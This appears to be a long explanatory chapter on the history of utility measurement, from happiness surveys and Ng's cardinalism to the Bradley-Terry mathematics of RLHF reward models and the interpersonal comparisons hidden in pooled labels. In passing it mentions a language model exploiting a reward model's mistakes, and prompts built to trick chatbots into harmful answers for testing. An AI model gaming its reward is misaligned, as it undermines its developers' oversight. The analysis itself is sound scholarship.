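Both sets of numbers put the answers in the right order, but Town A is happier on average with the first set and Town B with the second. An average depends on the distances between the numbers, so relabelling the answers can reverse the comparison, whereas squaring Ann's utility numbers could not change her purchases.

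Suppose Town C has two people who are not too happy, five who are pretty happy and three who are very happy, while Town D has three, five and two. C has the higher average however we number the answers, as long as happier answers get higher numbers. But people who answer "very happy" may not be equally happy. If the people who are not too happy are at 1, those who are pretty happy are at 2, and the very happy people are at 3 in C and 6 in D, then D's true average is 2.5 and C's is 2.1. The survey cannot show this because all five very happy people ticked the same box.

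Economists often deal with this by assuming that feelings in each group follow a bell curve. Unless the two curves have exactly the same spread, the wider one has a larger share of people at both extremes. Stretching the top of the scale far enough then favours the wider group, and stretching the bottom favours the narrower one. Bond and Lang conclude that, in large samples, some relabelling will almost always reverse the comparison. In a companion paper, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, children and disability, and could not obtain any of them without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. They also tested the hypothesis that different groups use the answers in the same way, and consistently rejected it.

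Even given the objection, some relabellings are more plausible than others. Town B ranks as happier only if the step from "pretty" to "very happy" is more than twice the step from "not too" to "pretty happy". Someone with good reason to think the steps are closer to equal can still conclude that Town A is happier. Bond and Lang themselves discuss restrictions that might make comparisons possible. A respondent who gives a number from 0 to 10 also presumably wants others to understand it, and treating the steps as equal is the simplest convention.

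In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald followed tens of thousands of people in three countries and found that those who reported lower satisfaction were later more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood. The relationship was close to a straight line, so each one-point drop on the scale went with a roughly similar increase in the chance of leaving.

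The numbers predict behaviour so regularly that they are hard to dismiss as meaningless, but a straight line does not prove that the steps are equal in feeling. The drop from 3 to 2 might be a much larger change in feeling than the drop from 8 to 7, while people respond less to each further unit of misery. The two effects could cancel and produce a straight line, just as Ann's choices between lotteries could combine the strength of her preferences with her dislike of risk. Anyone defending an extreme relabelling would therefore have to accept an equally odd connection between feelings and actions, which is a reason to doubt the relabelling but does not disprove it.

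### Ng's case for cardinal happiness

In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (1997), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng agrees that the theory of demand does not need cardinal utility. But he objects that many economists then refuse to use it for problems that do need it, such as how to distribute income. He compares this to insisting that he shave off his moustache because he does not need it for eating.

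Ng asks us to compare our present situation, the same situation plus an ant bite, and being thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid. A strict ordinalist can rank the three but cannot say that the step from the bite to the acid is larger than the step from no bite to the bite. Ng finds it incredible that anyone could believe this. In a later essay, *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024), he extends the example to two people. Most of us would agree that being thrown into boiling water would be at least a hundred times worse for you than an ant bite would be for me.

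These examples show that we can make some comparisons, but most policies involve smaller differences. For those, Ng wants to use Edgeworth's unit, the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure. He derives the equal weight of everyone's units from a principle about social welfare instead of assuming it. The principle is that society is better off if at least half the people notice that they are better off and nobody notices being worse off.

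In a society of two people, if Ann gains just enough to notice and Ben loses slightly too little to notice, society gains under this principle. If Ann loses just enough to notice and Ben gains slightly too little to notice, society loses. As Ben's change approaches the smallest one he can notice, these two results require that smallest change, his unit of welfare, to count the same as Ann's. Total welfare is the sum of these units.

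If Ann can distinguish 100 levels of pain between none and a bad toothache, and Ben only 50, then by Ng's method the toothache is twice as bad for Ann. But Ben may be just as miserable and only worse at telling one level of pain from the next. Ng insists that comparisons between people are judgements of fact, yet he gets his unit from a principle about what makes society better off, which Robbins would have called a value judgement.

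Ng has a stronger reply to the idea that minds are closed to one another. If feelings depend on the brain, someone who feels everything a thousand times as strongly as another person must differ physically, and scientists could in principle find the difference that Jevons thought nobody could discover. Ng admits the practical difficulties are still large. For most decisions he recommends adding up what people would pay, counting a dollar equally whoever receives it, and leaving inequality to taxes and transfers.

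### The experience machine

Even if scientists solved all these problems and built the perfect instrument Edgeworth imagined, they could not use it to determine whether experience is all that matters. Kahneman and colleagues accept this and apply their theory only where a separate value judgement has made experience a relevant standard.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument against treating experience as the only standard of welfare. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted. While you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, you would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Other people could plug in too, so you would not need to stay out for their sake. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not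 only to have the experience of it.

If a life goes well only because of its experiences, plugging in would make your life better, so it is hard to see why you should refuse for your own sake. But the argument infers what is good for people from what they would choose, the same step that caused trouble for the preference-satisfaction view. People might refuse because they fear the machine will break, or because they dislike giving up the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second explanation by asking students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. Many said they would stay, so attachment to the life they know probably explains part of the reluctance to plug in.

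Ng would probably be less reluctant than most to use the machine. He wants research into stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, which he thinks could greatly increase happiness because the pleasure does not fade with repetition. He thinks happiness is what people ultimately want for themselves, and calls a preference irrational if it reduces a person's own happiness and comes from neither ignorance nor concern for others. By that definition, someone who understands the machine and refuses it only because they want to write a real novel is irrational. But the definition assumes that only happiness is good for them, which Nozick disputes.

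Benjamin and colleagues note that thought experiments like Nozick's involve extreme situations. Their respondents faced ordinary decisions, and some still chose the option they predicted would make them less happy. Like Nozick's example, these choices show that people want things other than happiness, but not that those things make their lives go better.

Two people could have exactly the same feelings throughout their lives, even if one writes a novel and the other only seems to write one in the tank. A perfect hedonimeter would draw the same curve for both. Someone who thinks the real novelist has the better life does not dispute the readings, so more accurate readings could not change their mind.

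## What a reward model's score measures, and where its mathematics came from

Companies that build chatbots have often judged how good an answer is by asking people to choose between two. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A model with only this training may respond to a question about the capital of France by adding more questions about capitals. Developers therefore train it further, and one method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second program, the reward model, learns from people's choices to score answers, and the developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

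### From a choice to a score

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual procedure:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, which is a question or an instruction.
2. A person reads both answers and labels one as better.
3. The reward model, usually a language model altered so that it produces a single number, learns to score the chosen answers above the rejected ones.
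4. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person chooses A over B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

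Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. For each training label, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice.

| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Training gradually changes the reward model to reduce the average loss. Suppose people choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons. With a gap of 1 between the scores, the average loss is 0.58. Widening the gap to 2 would reduce the loss on the 73 labels that favour A, but would increase it by more on the other 27, and the average would rise to 0.67. The average loss is lowest when the gap gives a predicted probability that matches how often people choose A.

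If people always choose A, there is no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Lambert notes that developers usually train the reward model on the labels only once, so that it does not fit them too closely. People also sometimes pick the worse option by mistake, however large the gap. To allow for this, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time, so no predicted probability can exceed 95 per cent. Under this assumption, the same 73 choices out of 100 imply a gap of about 1.13 instead of 1, so the scores depend partly on what the developers assume about mistakes.

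### Other judges and other rewards

Human comparisons were central to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. As of 2026, developers also use several other sources of reward. According to Lambert, learning from preferences now mainly affects style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

One alternative is AI feedback, in which a language model chooses the better answer. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model picks the answer that better fits a written principle. These choices can train a reward model in the usual way, so the Bradley–Terry formula may still apply when no person has compared the answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but share systematic biases. For example, language models tend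 to prefer their own answers. The balance between human and AI labels in the newest models is not public, but Lambert thinks AI labels have not completely replaced human ones. Many in the industry regard human labels as a major advantage.

Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for answers to a particular prompt. If a museum curator asks for five mysterious artefacts, the rubric may require exactly five, each from a different culture. A language model checks an answer against the list. In one format that Lambert reproduces, each merit is weighted from 1 to 5, and common mistakes are weighted −1 or −2. Whoever sets the weights decides directly that one merit weighted 5 is worth five merits weighted 1, so nobody has to infer the size of the difference from choices.

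Software can often check whether an answer in mathematics or programming is correct, so developers can reward correct answers without asking anyone what they prefer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used this method extensively to train R1, a model that reasons step by step. It then added a final training stage that combined reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

### Why the score is not ordinal

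Hicks thought that any increasing series of numbers could represent a person's preferences as well as any other, but this is not true of reward scores. Suppose people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time. Each score gap is 1, so A scores 2 more than C, and the formula predicts that people choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. (The odds are 2.7 to 1 for each step, which multiply to 7.4 to 1.) A ranking would predict only that people usually choose A over C. If they actually did so 80 per cent of the time, no set of scores would fit all three percentages, but the ranking A, B, C would still hold.

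The size of the gaps also affects what the language model learns. Developers usually want it to score well without drifting too far from the model they started with, since the reward model is an imperfect judge and a language model that pursued the score alone could end up exploiting its mistakes. They therefore maximise

average score − β × drift,

where β is the weight of the penalty. The drift is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This makes each answer's new probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β).

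Suppose there are three possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and β is 1.

| Answer | Score | Probability after training | Alternative score | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 1.7% |
| Middle | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 4.7% |
| Best | 2 | 66.5% | 4 | 93.6% |

Both sets of scores put the answers in the same order, but the trained model gives the best answer about 67 per cent of the time with the first set and 94 per cent with the second.

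The scores are cardinal in the same sense as temperatures. Adding a constant to all of them has no effect, and neither does doubling them if we also double β. But changing the zero and unit can't turn scores of 0, 1, 2 into 0, 1, 4, and the two sets give different results whatever β we choose for each, even though they put the answers in the same order. The order would be enough if there were no penalty and the language model could learn to give any answer, because it would then always give the one with the highest score.

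Training also averages scores over the answers a model might give, as von Neumann and Morgenstern averaged the utilities of a lottery's prizes. Suppose one language model always gives the middle of three answers, while another gives the best answer 30 per cent of the time and the worst 70 per cent. If the worst, middle and best answers score 0, 1 and 2, the first model has the higher average, by 1 to 0.6. If they score 0, 1 and 4, the second does, by 1.2 to 1.

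A model can have a higher average score even when people usually prefer the other model's answers. With scores of 0, 1 and 4, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose the erratic model's answer in 47 per cent of comparisons. Its best answer scores 3 points above the middle one, but a win by 3 points still counts as one win. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point with another set of three answers. When training restricts which models are possible, as a penalty for drift does, maximising the average score and maximising the chance of being preferred can lead to different models.

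### Measuring preferences by inconsistency

If Clara chooses one bundle on Monday and another on Tuesday, though she could afford either on both days, she violates Samuelson's weak axiom. The Bradley–Terry model instead uses such reversals to measure how far apart the options are. The more often she changes her mind, the smaller the estimated gap.

This idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. People who lift two weights make more mistakes about which is heavier when the weights are nearly equal. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone used the same principle to measure opinions, such as how serious people think different crimes are. He assumed that the impression a thing makes varies from moment to moment around an average, following a bell curve, so people often reverse their judgement of two things whose averages are close.

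The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve from Thurstone's, but the choice of curve makes little difference for small gaps. If people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, the simplest version of Thurstone's model predicts that they will choose A over C 89 per cent of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 88. Over five such steps, Bradley–Terry predicts that people will choose the lower option about once in 150 comparisons, while Thurstone's model predicts about once in 1,000. We therefore cannot infer much about large gaps from labels on close pairs unless we know which curve is right.

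Thurstone's method resembles Edgeworth's attempt to measure pleasure, which treated all just-noticeable increases in pleasure as equal. Thurstone, Bradley and Terry treat differences as equal if people notice them equally often. Neither assumption follows from the choices people make. Suppose people choose the higher-scored option 73 per cent of the time in two pairs, one near the top of the scale and one near the bottom. We could stretch the scale so that the gap near the top is larger, and change the formula to make the same predictions. The simple formula is convenient, but predicting choices well would not prove that equal gaps in score reflect equally strong preferences.

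Later researchers derived the formula from other assumptions. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce assumed that adding further options does not change the relative odds of choosing A or B. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden assumed that people always choose the option with the highest utility, but that part of the utility varies in ways the economist cannot see. He used this approach to forecast how people would travel to work. On McFadden's interpretation, a commuter who takes the bus on 73 per cent of days may be following a consistent rule, such as taking it whenever it rains, and the choices look random only because the economist has no record of the weather.

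McFadden's version makes reward modelling look familiar to an economist. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes training a reward model on comparisons as estimating a choice model by maximum likelihood, that is, finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The percentages in a set of labels may reflect both people changing their minds and people disagreeing with one another, and the formula does not separate the two.

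### Inferring goals from behaviour

A second line of research began with economists who used a series of decisions to estimate what people were trying to achieve. In 1987 John Rust studied the records of a maintenance manager who decided when to replace bus engines in Madison, Wisconsin. Replacing an engine early wastes money, while waiting raises running costs and the risk of a breakdown. Rust assumed that the manager was balancing these costs over time, and worked out what costs would explain his decisions.

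Computer scientists call a similar problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act to earn a given reward. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from someone's actions. Stuart Russell posed it under this name in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. They recognised that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every action earned a reward of zero, for instance, any behaviour would be optimal. Economists had faced the same kind of difficulty since Pareto's time, when they found that many sets of utilities fit the same purchases.

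Rawat refers to inverse reinforcement learning's "dynamic discrete choice lineage", meaning the kind of estimation that Rust did. He also contrasts economists, who usually estimate people's objectives to understand what they do, with engineers, who usually take the objective as given and look for the best way to achieve it. Developers who use reward models do both. They estimate what people prefer, as Rust did with the manager, and then train another system to maximise the estimate. An error in Rust's estimate would not have changed how the manager replaced engines, but a language model trained on a faulty score learns to produce whatever scores highly.

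### What the AI researchers cited

Christiano and colleagues brought preference learning to large neural networks. They trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games by showing people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

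Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry, Luce, and the psychologist Roger Shepard, but no economist, when they introduce the formula. They also compare their scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They mention Ng and Russell's method as an alternative when people can demonstrate a task, which is difficult for a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. They suggest their method could be a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward. The paper therefore borrows directly from the study of paired comparisons and at most indirectly from econometrics.

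Ordinalists such as Hicks replaced quantities of utility with rankings because the theory of demand did not need quantities. Christiano and colleagues wanted quantities from the start, since ordinary reinforcement learning needs numerical rewards that it can add up. They asked people for comparisons because, in some tasks, these were easier to give than numerical scores and just as useful.

Christiano and colleagues score a clip by adding up the scores of its moments, as Edgeworth added up pleasure. They note that this treats people as indifferent to when things happen within the clip. The students who preferred the longer cold-water trial were not indifferent, because a milder ending improved their opinion of the whole trial. The assumption probably does little harm in a two-second clip. Reward models for chatbots usually avoid it by giving one score to a complete answer.

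Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, examine what the method takes for granted. They list four assumptions that come from established theories:

1. Human preferences and goals exist.
2. All of them can be quantified and measured.
3. A higher reward corresponds to better behaviour.
4. Problems of maximising reward have optimal solutions.

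They also list six "presumptions" that developers rely on in practice. Developers presume, for example, that pairwise comparisons are a suitable basis for human values, that changes in people's preferences over time do not undermine the reward, and that one model can represent many people.

An ordinalist would accept the first assumption, at least as a claim about rankings, but not the second. On this point reward modelling is closer to Edgeworth than to Hicks, though it starts from the kind of choices Hicks preferred as evidence.

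Lambert and colleagues trace a history from a French logic textbook of 1662 through Bentham and the philosopher Frank Ramsey to von Neumann and Morgenstern. They discuss Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's use of comparisons between people, and they cite Sen's 1973 criticism of revealed preference. But they don't mention Pareto, Robbins, Hicks or Samuelson, even in their references. The corresponding chapter of Lambert's 2026 book also leaves out the ordinalists of the 1930s. Readers therefore meet objections to ordinalist ideas without learning who proposed those ideas. Neither text gives evidence of direct borrowing from the ordinalists, though they may still have had an influence, since textbooks can spread ideas without naming the people who proposed them.

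### Whether comparisons are enough

People who compare answers often record how much better one is, for example on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert reports that developers usually keep only which answer won. Meta tried to use the extra information in Llama 2 by requiring a wider gap between the two answers' scores when people had a stronger preference. It dropped this from Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as it scaled up its models.

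Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers are discarding information they need. Suppose one language model gives better medical advice and another writes better poems. Two developers agree about which medical answer and which poem is better, so they would label every pair of answers the same way. But one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry, so they prefer different models. An algorithm that uses only the labels must pick the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum use this argument to prove that no such algorithm can always find the model a developer prefers. Pearce's example of the kindergarten children works similarly, with children in place of prompts.

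The proof matters only if a developer cannot have the best answer to every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum provide some evidence that training involves trade-offs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss on the 100 test examples they followed fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

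The proof also assumes that every label identifies the better answer, with no random mistakes. A defender of the Bradley–Terry model can reply that these mistakes supply the missing information about strength. Whitfill and Slocum answer with an example. Suppose two answers differ only by an obvious spelling error, while in another pair one answer gives sound medical advice and the other dangerous advice. People would choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so the model would infer similar gaps, although the medical error matters far more.

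This objection seems good, and it also applies in reverse. If two answers recommend different doses of a drug and the labellers cannot tell which dose is safe, they will split about evenly, and the model will give the answers nearly equal scores. How consistently people choose depends on how easily they can see a difference as well as on how much it matters.

Their other objections to the Bradley–Terry model are weaker. They point out that most sets of labels compare each pair of answers only once, which cannot show how often people would choose each answer. But a reward model learns from many similar pairs, just as a pollster can estimate how a group will vote without asking anyone twice. They also find that the strengths of preference people report across thousands of pairs do not follow the model's curve. But that curve describes how choices between the same two answers vary, and does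 not imply that the gaps between different pairs follow any particular pattern.

To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 judgements, and the labellers said that giving an amount took only about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing an answer. One labeller gave a high value, 6.34, to replacing an answer that contained only a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures. A comparison between two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family" received 0.13. Whitfill and Slocum then trained models so that the gaps between scores matched the amounts.

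Marshall also measured desire by what people would pay, which is reasonable for small sums. But the labellers never had to pay, so their answers may reflect what sounds appropriate rather than what they would pay for.

In the most direct test, people compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured a model they liked at least as much as the other in 90 per cent of 401 cases, while training on choices alone did so in 83 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that the amounts contain useful information. Another experiment found a larger advantage, but its "true" preferences came from an existing reward model, so it could not test whether people report the strength of their preferences accurately.

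The results were less clear when Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on the amounts in the usual way. The model agreed with people's choices 51.6 per cent of the time, against 51.1 per cent for DPO, so both did little better than chance. It did better than DPO when larger amounts counted for more (56.7 against 52.8 per cent), but worse on differences of style (55.6 against 66.7 per cent). We should expect some of this if training on the amounts gives up small improvements for important ones.

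Whitfill and Slocum say they want to recover the preferences of the model's developer rather than combine those of different people. Yet the labellers supplied the amounts. A labeller who puts a high price on sound medical advice probably does not need it herself, so she has to guess how much it matters to a patient or to the company that employs her.

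## How pooled training labels compare people

Developers usually train a single reward model on many people's labels, and when those people disagree, the model still has to give one answer the higher score. It therefore combines their preferences, using weights that nobody states. Robbins and Hicks thought that anyone who adds up different people's satisfactions has to choose weights for them. Reward modelling can still look like a continuation of the economists' refusal to compare people, because labellers only choose between answers and nobody asks whether one labeller cares more than another.

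### One disagreement, three results

Suppose 60 per cent of labellers prefer answer A by 1 unit and 40 per cent prefer answer B by 5 units, and assume for now that a unit means the same for everyone. On average, B is ahead by 1.4 units. What the reward model learns depends on how consistently people choose the answer they prefer.

| How people choose | Labels for A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
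| Everyone always picks their favourite | 60% | 0.41 |
| Everyone errs as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts | 44% | −0.24 |
| A's supporters are careful and B's are hasty | 70% | 0.86 |

In the first row, only the number of people on each side matters, so the result would be the same if B's supporters preferred it by 500 units. This is a majority vote, which doesn't require comparing different people's satisfactions. Hicks would still have declined to rank A and B, because either choice gives some people the answer they like less.

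In the second row, A's supporters care so little that they pick A only 73 per cent of the time, while B's supporters pick B 99.3 per cent of the time. A therefore gets about 44 per cent of the labels (0.6 × 73.1 + 0.4 × 0.7). In the third row, everyone cares as much as before, but A's supporters read carefully and pick A 99.3 per cent of the time, while B's supporters hurry and pick B only 73 per cent of the time.

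The labels therefore reflect how consistently people choose, which is not the same as how much they care. If we take the second row to show that people prefer B on the whole, we are making an interpersonal comparison, because we assume that a given amount of inconsistency goes with the same strength of preference in everyone.

Pooling the labels assumes that the noise in everyone's choices is equally strong, and we cannot use the labels to test this. If Ben feels everything ten times as strongly as Ann, including the passing whims that make him change his mind, he chooses exactly as inconsistently as she does. Jevons made a similar point about purchases. The assumption provides a common unit for comparing people's feelings, as did Edgeworth's axiom that the smallest noticeable steps in pleasure are equal for everyone.

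Researchers often state this assumption in their mathematical set-up. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) says it is common to assume that every labeller errs according to the Bradley–Terry formula. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each labeller their own utilities but gives all of them the same scale of random error.

The assumption probably began when researchers applied a model of one person to a group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that Luce and Shepard were modelling individuals, whereas developers usually fit one reward to a whole population. In a model of one person, the amount of noise in choices only sets the unit of that person's scale, but in a model of several people it also determines how their units convert into one another.

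One of Lambert and colleagues' presumptions is that training a single model represents many users "by aggregating and comparing individual utilities", and they note that economists disagree about whether anyone can do this. So a pooled reward model does not follow the ordinalists in refusing to compare people. If we treat its scores as a measure of what people want overall, we make the kind of comparison that Robbins wanted economists to state openly.

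People who label more pairs also count for more, because each label adds one term to the loss that training reduces. If each of B's supporters labelled twice as many pairs as each of A's, A's share in the first row would fall from 60 to 43 per cent.

### How much a strong preference counts

Even if everyone's choices are equally noisy, pooling their labels does not give the average strength of their preferences. In the second row of the table, B leads by 1.4 on average, but by only 0.24 in the reward model. Someone who prefers B by 5 units already picks it almost every time, so a much stronger preference would barely change the labels.

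*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which pooled labels favour one answer although the average preference favours the other. If 70 per cent of people prefer the first answer by 1 unit, they each choose it 73 per cent of the time. Their labels alone give it 0.7 × 73, or 51 per cent of the total, so the reward model prefers it however strongly the other 30 per cent prefer the second. If they prefer the second by 100 units, the average favours the second by 29.3 units, but the reward model still ranks it lower.

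Aouad and colleagues also work out how much weight pooling gives to each person, assuming that scores are weighted sums of an answer's features and that differences between answers follow a bell curve. If p is the probability that a labeller picks the first answer in a pair, the weight on that labeller's utilities is proportional to the average of p(1 − p) over all the pairs, so people who choose more predictably get less weight. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone choosing at random, 0.20 when p is 73 per cent and less than 0.01 when p is 99.3 per cent.

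Under the paper's assumptions, the weight given to a labeller's preference eventually shrinks in proportion to the preference's strength. The lower weight then offsets the greater strength, so the labeller's influence levels off. The paper's conclusion that labellers with extremely strong preferences are ignored is therefore too strong.

Aouad and colleagues want to recover people's average utility, and they cite Harsanyi's theorem as the reason for averaging. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so they set them by treating everyone symmetrically. But in their model each person's unit of utility depends on how noisy that person's choices are, so the assumption of equal noise determines how much each person counts in the average.

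The same labels can also come from groups with opposite average preferences. Suppose that in another group, 76 per cent prefer B by 1 unit and 24 per cent prefer A by 5. If everyone errs as the formula predicts, A gets about 44 per cent of the labels, both in this group and in the one in the second row of the table. Yet the average favours A by 0.44 in this group and B by 1.4 in the table's. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this can happen whenever the chance of choosing an answer does not rise in a straight line with the strength of preference.

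Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a similar result for people who always pick their favourite. Even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank answers by average utility. They also showed that ordinary training does rank answers correctly if, roughly, people's departures from the average utility are random in the same way for every answer.

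Their main example breaks this condition. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' labels. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly and badly harms those who need the money. Pigou could have called this a loss of welfare because the poorer students lose more than the others gain, but an economist who refuses to compare one person's gains with another's losses could not reach that conclusion. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

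Aouad and colleagues propose fitting the scores only to which answer wins each comparison, not to the percentage of labels it wins. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the answer that wins most of the labels also has the higher average utility. They tested this on 200 people simulated by a language model from real people's survey answers. The share of pairs on which the scores disagreed with the average utilities fell from about 12 to 8 per cent. But they had calculated each simulated person's utilities from that person's choice probabilities, assuming equal noise across people, so the experiment could not test whether a unit of utility means the same for two people.

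### Pooling as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, when different people's labels conflict, training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the other answers. Arrow used this voting method, as practised in clubs, as an example. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back through Bradley and Terry to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, so the connection is older than reward modelling.

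As in Arrow's example, an extra option can change how two others rank. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers always pick A over B and 40 per cent always pick B over A. With only these two answers, A gets the higher score. Now add a copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and with the copy. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with the copy, an average of 70 per cent. B now gets the higher score, although no labeller's preference between A and B has changed.

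Pearce thought it worth knowing how many options a person ranks between two others, but here the number is misleading because the extra answer is only a copy. Language models often write several versions of the same answer, so the problem could arise in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe reducing it by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but developers then have to decide what counts as close.

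The example violates Arrow's independence condition, so his theorem does not rule out ranking answers by their Borda count. But ordinalists who made no comparisons between people still accepted the Pareto principle, and a reward model can violate that too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that if scores must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, training with the Bradley–Terry formula can rank B above A even when every labeller prefers A.

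Suppose the three answers at the start of the proof have only two features, detail and clarity. The long answer has 2 units of detail and 1 of clarity, the medium answer has 1 of each, and the short answer has none. Sixty per cent of labellers value a unit of detail at 1 and a unit of clarity at 3. The other 40 per cent value them at −3 and 1. The first group therefore ranks the answers from longest to shortest, and the second ranks them from shortest to longest.

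Because the two rankings are exact opposites, the best fit puts the medium answer halfway between the other two. This requires a weight of about 0.27 on detail and zero on clarity, although everyone values clarity. If we add a near-copy of each answer, with slightly less detail and an equal gain in clarity, everyone prefers the copy to the original. But the two are so similar that comparing them hardly affects the weights, so the reward model scores the copy lower.

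A reward model with unrestricted scores cannot overrule a unanimous preference, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues note that many real reward models learn the features as well as the weights, and that later work extends the result to some richer models. The proof shows that reward models with restricted scores can overrule a unanimous preference, but not how often they do. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a training method with fewer such violations.

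### When disagreement is only error

Developers could reply that labellers are not expressing their own preferences. Lambert and colleagues report that companies generally give them detailed instructions about which styles or values to prioritise. If two labellers apply the same instructions and disagree, at least one of them has probably made a mistake. On this view, when A wins 60 per cent of the labels, the other 40 per cent are errors, so there are no losses to weigh against other people's gains.

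Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether this defence works depends on the labellers' role. If they are extending the designers' judgement to answers the designers have no time to read, the designers can overrule them and reasonably treat disagreement as noise. If they are giving evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, disagreement can also be error. But if they are giving evidence about what a community thinks, or have authority to decide on its behalf, their disagreement is part of what the designers need to know.

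The defence therefore works best when the instructions determine which answer to pick. If a company asks for the answer that follows its published refund policy, a labeller who dislikes the policy should still pick that answer. If it asks which of two jokes is funnier, labellers have to use their own taste. The customers in the Pell Grant example were saying what they wanted to read, so the defence does not apply to them. Lambert and colleagues also ask whether professional labellers follow their instructions or their own values.

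Even if every labeller follows instructions, pooled labels are comparable only if the instructions were the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which labellers chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained reward models on these labels and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25 per cent for the model trained on both. Pooling the labels thus set a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody had chosen.

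Developers could check whether disagreement between labellers is error by asking the same people the same question again. If every labeller has a 60 per cent chance of picking A each time, a person's two choices will match about 52 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of labellers always pick A and 40 per cent always pick B, the two choices will always match. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person can be enough to work out how preferences vary across a population, but one is not. The test needs a record of who gave each label, and ordinary training pools the labels without one. Consistent choices also don't rule out error, because a labeller may misread the instructions the same way both times.

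## Whether users are better off when models are trained on approval

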